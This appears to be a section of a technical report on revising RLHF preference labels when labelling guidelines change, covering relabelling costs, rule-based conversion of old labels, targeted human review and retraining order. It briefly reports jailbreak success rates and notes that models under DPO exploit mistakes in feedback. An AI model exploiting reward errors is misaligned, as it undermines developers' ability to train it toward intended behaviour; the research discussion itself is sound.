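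Discarding a whole dataset can be wasteful. If a revision affects 8% of 100,000 pairs, the developer would lose 92,000 valid labels. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes a dilemma in which a model trained only on new data may forget what it learned before, but full retraining is too expensive.

Discarding only the affected pairs is much cheaper, but it leaves the reward model with no training data on the subject of the revision. It can be a sensible first step when the old rule was harmful, if the developer collects replacements soon.

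### What relabelling costs

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, each of which takes a rater five minutes, and raters earn $20 an hour. Suppose also that the revision affects 8% of the comparisons, and that a filter flags 12% of the dataset for review and catches 95% of the affected comparisons.

| | Relabel everything | Relabel flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs to judge | 100,000 | 12,000 |
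| Rater time | 8,333 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Cost | About $167,000 | $20,000 |
| Stale pairs left | 0 | 400 |

Raters would find that 7,600 of the flagged pairs fall under the new rule and 4,400 are false alarms. The false alarms would cost about $7,300, a small expense for missing fewer of the affected pairs.

The effect of the 400 stale pairs depends on how they are distributed. If they are spread evenly over the affected pairs, 5% of the labels there are stale, and the correct lead falls only from 2.20 to 1.82. But filters tend to miss particular kinds of pair. A filter that searches for English words might miss every affected prompt in Spanish, and the reward model would then learn to score responses to Spanish prompts as if the rule had never changed.

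A developer can check for stale pairs that the filter missed by having raters judge a random sample of the pairs it passed. With 400 stale pairs among 88,000, a sample of about 660 has a 95% chance of containing at least one and costs $1,100 to judge. Extra samples from small languages and rare categories would be wise.

The developer can start building the filter from the category labels on the prompts. If a change applies to any topic, such as adding "and equally complete", an AI grader can judge each pair under both versions of the guidelines and flag the pairs where its choice changes. Raters decide which response wins, so the grader can be wrong about that as long as it flags the pairs the revision might affect.

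Several costs fall outside this sum:

- **Retraining raters.** After a revision, every rater needs the kind of training that Kim and colleagues describe for newcomers. Three paid hours for each of 50 raters would cost $3,000. The owners also have to update the gold set first, or it will penalise raters who follow the new rule.
- **Delay.** If those 50 raters each work 20 hours a week, the flagged pairs take one week and the full dataset takes more than eight. The developer has to pause training during that time or continue with labels it knows are wrong.
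- **Running training again.** *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, notes that traditional RLHF has no way to take in an update without repeating the whole process.
- **Broken comparisons.** Evaluation scores from before the revision used the old rule, so the developer has to judge the old model's answers again.

Raters may also apply the new guidelines less consistently than the old ones. A later abstract of *The Realignment Problem*, a study of how to update models when policies change, lists problems with relabelling, including ambiguous wording, drift in how raters interpret it, and lower consistency. This strengthens the case for leaving unaffected labels alone, because raters who judge 92,000 unaffected pairs again will introduce new mistakes as well as correct old ones.

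### Converting labels by rule

Old labels are easy to convert when a developer merges categories, but when a developer reverses a rule, swapping the winner and loser can produce bad labels.

Reversing old labels after a rule change corrects only some of them. For example, suppose the revised rules let an assistant translate text containing a slur. In one old pair, labellers preferred a refusal to a faithful translation, so reversing the label corrects it. In another, they preferred a polite refusal to one that lectured the user. Both responses are now wrong, and reversing that label would teach the assistant to lecture people.

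Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *The Realignment Problem*, introduced a conversion method called TRACE that separates these cases. A language model checks both answers in every old pair against the new policy, and the result determines what happens to the pair:

| Old winner | Old loser | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the new policy | Complies | Swap them |
| Breaks the new policy | Breaks it too | Train against both, or write a better answer |
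| Complies | Complies or breaks it | Keep the old winner |

TRACE then updates the existing assistant without new human labels. On the pairs it keeps, it penalises changes from the assistant's earlier behaviour. It also gives more weight to the corrections that seem to move the assistant furthest towards the new policy.

The researchers tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their synthetic benchmark had a policy with four topics, and the revision left two of these unchanged, reversed one and tightened another. For comparison, they trained models from the beginning on a full set of new labels. The attack figures below are averages over this benchmark and PKU-SafeRLHF:

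| | Converted labels | Full set of new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the target policy | 70.2% | 100% (the reference) |
| Attacks that succeed by hiding a request in fiction | 27.3% | 11.3% |
| Attacks that succeed by discouraging refusals | 19.7% | 12.8% |

People preferred the fully retrained models' answers 68.2% of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.6% of the time on the synthetic benchmark. An earlier method that only suppresses unwanted answers reached 54.7% agreement with the policy, and TRACE was clearly better. But 70% agreement is too low for a rule that matters to safety.

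The comparison has two weaknesses. The "full set of new labels" came from a program, so it contained none of the mistakes real raters would make. The paper also describes moving models from the new policy back to the old one, yet says people judged the answers by the new policy. The general conclusion that conversion recovers some but not all of the benefit is more reliable than the exact figures.

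A more basic limit is that TRACE checks only whether each answer complies with the new policy. In a 2026 presentation of the method, Sen Sharma and colleagues explain that if both answers comply, the pair provides no new preference and TRACE keeps it unchanged. Both answers about freezing rice comply with any reasonable policy, so the short one would remain the winner even after the developer added "and equally complete". The method suits revisions that change what the assistant may do. When a revision changes which of two acceptable answers is better, a person or a model has to compare them again.

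*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), a study of ordinary label errors, offers some evidence on whether to swap the labels on bad pairs or delete the pairs. It looked for mistakes in 160,490 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and used an AI judge to confirm them. Swapping the labels on 2,890 pairs and deleting 974 in which both answers were faulty gave the best results. A cheaper filter without the judge deleted 8,344 pairs, including 4,969 that the judge rated as fine, and still achieved most of the improvement.

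Overall accuracy improved by only about half a percentage point, which isn't surprising when the repair affected 2.4% of the data. A developer who repairs labels after a revision should measure the effect in the category the revision concerns.

### Choosing which pairs people should see

If an AI grader can apply the new guidelines reasonably well, it can relabel everything, and people can check the pairs it probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to find those pairs:

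1. A language model labels every pair from written instructions and a few examples.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels and ranks the pairs by how strongly its scores support each label.
3. The labels that the scores contradict most strongly are probably wrong, so a program flips them. People judge the next most doubtful pairs.
4. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels, counting each several times, together with the AI labels that the scores supported. The process then repeats.

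On HH-RLHF, the language model's own labels matched people's preferences 74.7% of the time. With human labels for 6% of the data, the reward model's accuracy reached 89.6%. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. When Xu and colleagues chose the HH-RLHF pairs carefully, each human label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as when they picked pairs at random. Without any human labels, accuracy was only 75.7% after five rounds.

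The researchers also trained assistants on the resulting labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of a model without preference training. On HH-RLHF, the assistant trained with targeted labels won 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for one trained entirely on human labels and 49.2% for one trained on AI labels alone. The process probably removed some of the noise in the human labels.

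At the prices in the earlier example, human labels for 6% to 7% of 100,000 pairs would cost $10,000 to $11,700, about half as much as reviewing the flagged pairs. But the method would replace 92,000 valid human labels with AI ones, which seems a poor trade. It might be better to use it only on the 12,000 flagged pairs, although Xu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they used too small a part of the data.

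The method was tested on a language model's mistakes, not on a change of guidelines. A reward model trained on the old labels will reproduce the old rule, so the search for mistakes will miss the stale labels and flag the few that follow the new rule. Step 3 would then flip those few back to the old rule. The AI grader therefore has to relabel the pairs under the new guidelines before the search begins.

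A revision can also affect the example answers that developers use to train an assistant before training it on preferences. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies a way to update these answers without rewriting them all. The current model writes an alternative to each example, and a judge picks the better of the two for the training set. The developer then trains a new model on the updated set.

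Models with 2 or 7 billion parameters supervised models with 7 or 70 billion, so the examples and the comparisons both contained many mistakes. In all four tests, which covered mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, refining the examples helped more than using the same kind of feedback for DPO, which brought little or no improvement. The result was similar when hurried human workers supervised the 70-billion-parameter model. DPO worked well when the comparisons were fully reliable, so the advantage of refining the examples depends on poor supervision.

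In a revision, having labellers compare two model-written answers instead of writing one themselves would save time. If writing an example takes 15 minutes and comparing two takes five, updating 5,000 examples at $20 an hour costs about $8,300 instead of $25,000. This only works if the model can already write an answer that follows the new rule, perhaps with the rule in its instructions. The developer would still have to repair outdated preference pairs.

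### Telling the reward model which rule applied

Old and new labels conflict because an ordinary reward model's input doesn't include the rule behind each label. If the developer adds that rule to the input, one model can learn to score the short answer 2.20 higher than the other answer under the old rule and 2.20 lower under the new one. When training the assistant, the developer gives the reward model only the new rule.

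Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), tested whether reward models can use such information. They built a dataset in which every pair of answers appears twice, with a one-sentence criterion that makes one answer better the first time and the other answer better the second time. A model that ignores the criterion therefore does no better than chance. For an essay on pineapple as a pizza topping, for example, one criterion is coverage of nutritional facts and history, and the other is coverage of the effect on the food industry.

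These are the results for a reward model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 paired test cases:

| | Without the criterion | With the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on such pairs | 51.0% | 86.7% |
| After training on such pairs | 51.1% | 98.5% |

The prompts in the test were new to the model, which suggests that it had learned to read criteria instead of memorising them. But the data, written by GPT-4 Turbo, had deliberately clear choices. On a separate dataset with less clear-cut cases, the trained model reached only 78.7%.

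The model also sometimes failed to follow its instructions. When the researchers told it to prefer bad answers, it still gave the usual winner the higher score in 51.8% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, where perfect compliance would have produced 0%. After a revision, most of the labels still follow the old guidelines, so the most likely failure is that the reward model applies the old rule regardless of the instructions in its input.

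If it works, this method saves the most relabelling, because all 100,000 old labels stay valid as records of the old rule. The developer still needs some new labels to teach and test the new rule. At the same prices as before, 2,000 new labels would cost about $3,300, a sixth of the cost of reviewing the flagged pairs. However, nobody has shown that 2,000 would be enough.

The reward model's input should contain the wording of the rule, since the model can't infer an unfamiliar rule from a tag such as "version 7". Pitis and colleagues used short criteria and scenarios, so their results don't show whether a reward model could use a long guideline document. It seems safer to attach only the few lines that apply to the pair.

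### Changing labels while training is under way

A revision during training affects the labels, the reward model and the assistant, and each depends on the one before. The order below lets the developer catch mistakes before paying for the most expensive step. No published study has tested the whole sequence, and the support for the individual steps varies:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Tag every label with its guideline version | Practice only |
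| 2. Relabel or convert the affected pairs | Experiments, mostly with simulated changes of policy |
| 3. Retrain the reward model | OpenAI's repair of its refusal data, and common practice |
| 4. Recheck the reward model's rankings and score scale | Experiments for rankings, mainly practice for scale |
| 5. Restart the assistant from a chosen checkpoint | Practice, with indirect evidence |
| 6. Compare models on old and new test sets | Practice only |

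For step 4, a developer can use a test from Mu and colleagues, with ideal answers that follow the new rule. Before reinforcement learning, Mu and colleagues measured how often a reward function scored a worse answer above the ideal one on held-out prompts. To make scores comparable across prompts, they subtracted the ideal answer's score from the scores of the other answers to the same prompt.

The scale of a retrained reward model's scores needs a separate check, because the model can rank every answer correctly and still produce larger or smaller score differences than before. If the differences are half as large, the penalty for moving away from the starting model is effectively twice as strong, and the assistant will learn less. Fixed thresholds, such as Meta's safety cut-off of 0.15, can also stop working.

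The developer can score a few hundred unaffected pairs with both the old and new reward models and rescale the new scores to match the old spread. *TaP* (2025) instead adds a loss term that keeps the reward model's scores between −5 and 5, to make reinforcement learning more stable. The developer also needs to refit any weights for Rule-Based Rewards, since they were chosen to work with the old scores.

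In step 5, a checkpoint is a saved version of the assistant. The simplest choice is the version from just before preference training, which hasn't learned anything from the old labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic retrained its assistants in each round of data collection instead of continuing to train the existing ones. But it did this to benefit from better data, not because its guidelines had changed, and it didn't report a comparison with continued training.

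Experiments by Ye and colleagues provide indirect evidence for restarting. When comparisons were unreliable, DPO needed a strong penalty to stop the model from exploiting mistakes in the feedback, but that penalty also prevented the large changes needed to correct what the model had learned earlier. An assistant trained for weeks on an old rule might be hard to correct for the same reason.

Restarting can be expensive, so a developer may prefer a later checkpoint. The developer can run a fixed set of prompts on each checkpoint and pick the last one that doesn't yet show the old habit. If the frozen copy used for the penalty already follows the old rule, the penalty will pull the new assistant back towards that rule. TRACE reduces this problem by applying its penalty only to pairs that the revision didn't change.

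*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) proposes a way to avoid retraining the assistant from scratch. The developer reduces the influence of selected pairs on the reward model, then trains the existing assistant only on the affected prompts while limiting changes to its answers on all others. The researchers designed this method to fix particular bad answers, so its usefulness after a change of guidelines is uncertain.

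Step 6 needs two sets of labels for the same test pairs, one under each version of the guidelines. Suppose the revision reverses the winner in 8% of test pairs, and each reward model picks the right winner 75% of the time by the rule it was trained on:

| Reward model | Accuracy on old labels | Accuracy on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained under the old rule | 75% | 71% |
| Trained under the new rule | 71% | 75% |

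The new model loses 4 points on the old test set only because it does what the developer wants. If it lost 9 points, something would have gone wrong, and the developer should check the pairs the revision didn't affect, where accuracy should be unchanged.

Relabelled test pairs are better than a fresh batch of data for measuring the effect of a new labelling rule. In *CharacterFlywheel*, reward models got only about 55% to 60% of pairs right on later batches of one kind of chat data before they were trained on those batches. Low accuracy on new data can therefore come from new prompts and answers as well as from a new rule, and only a test that keeps the prompts and answers the same can separate these causes.
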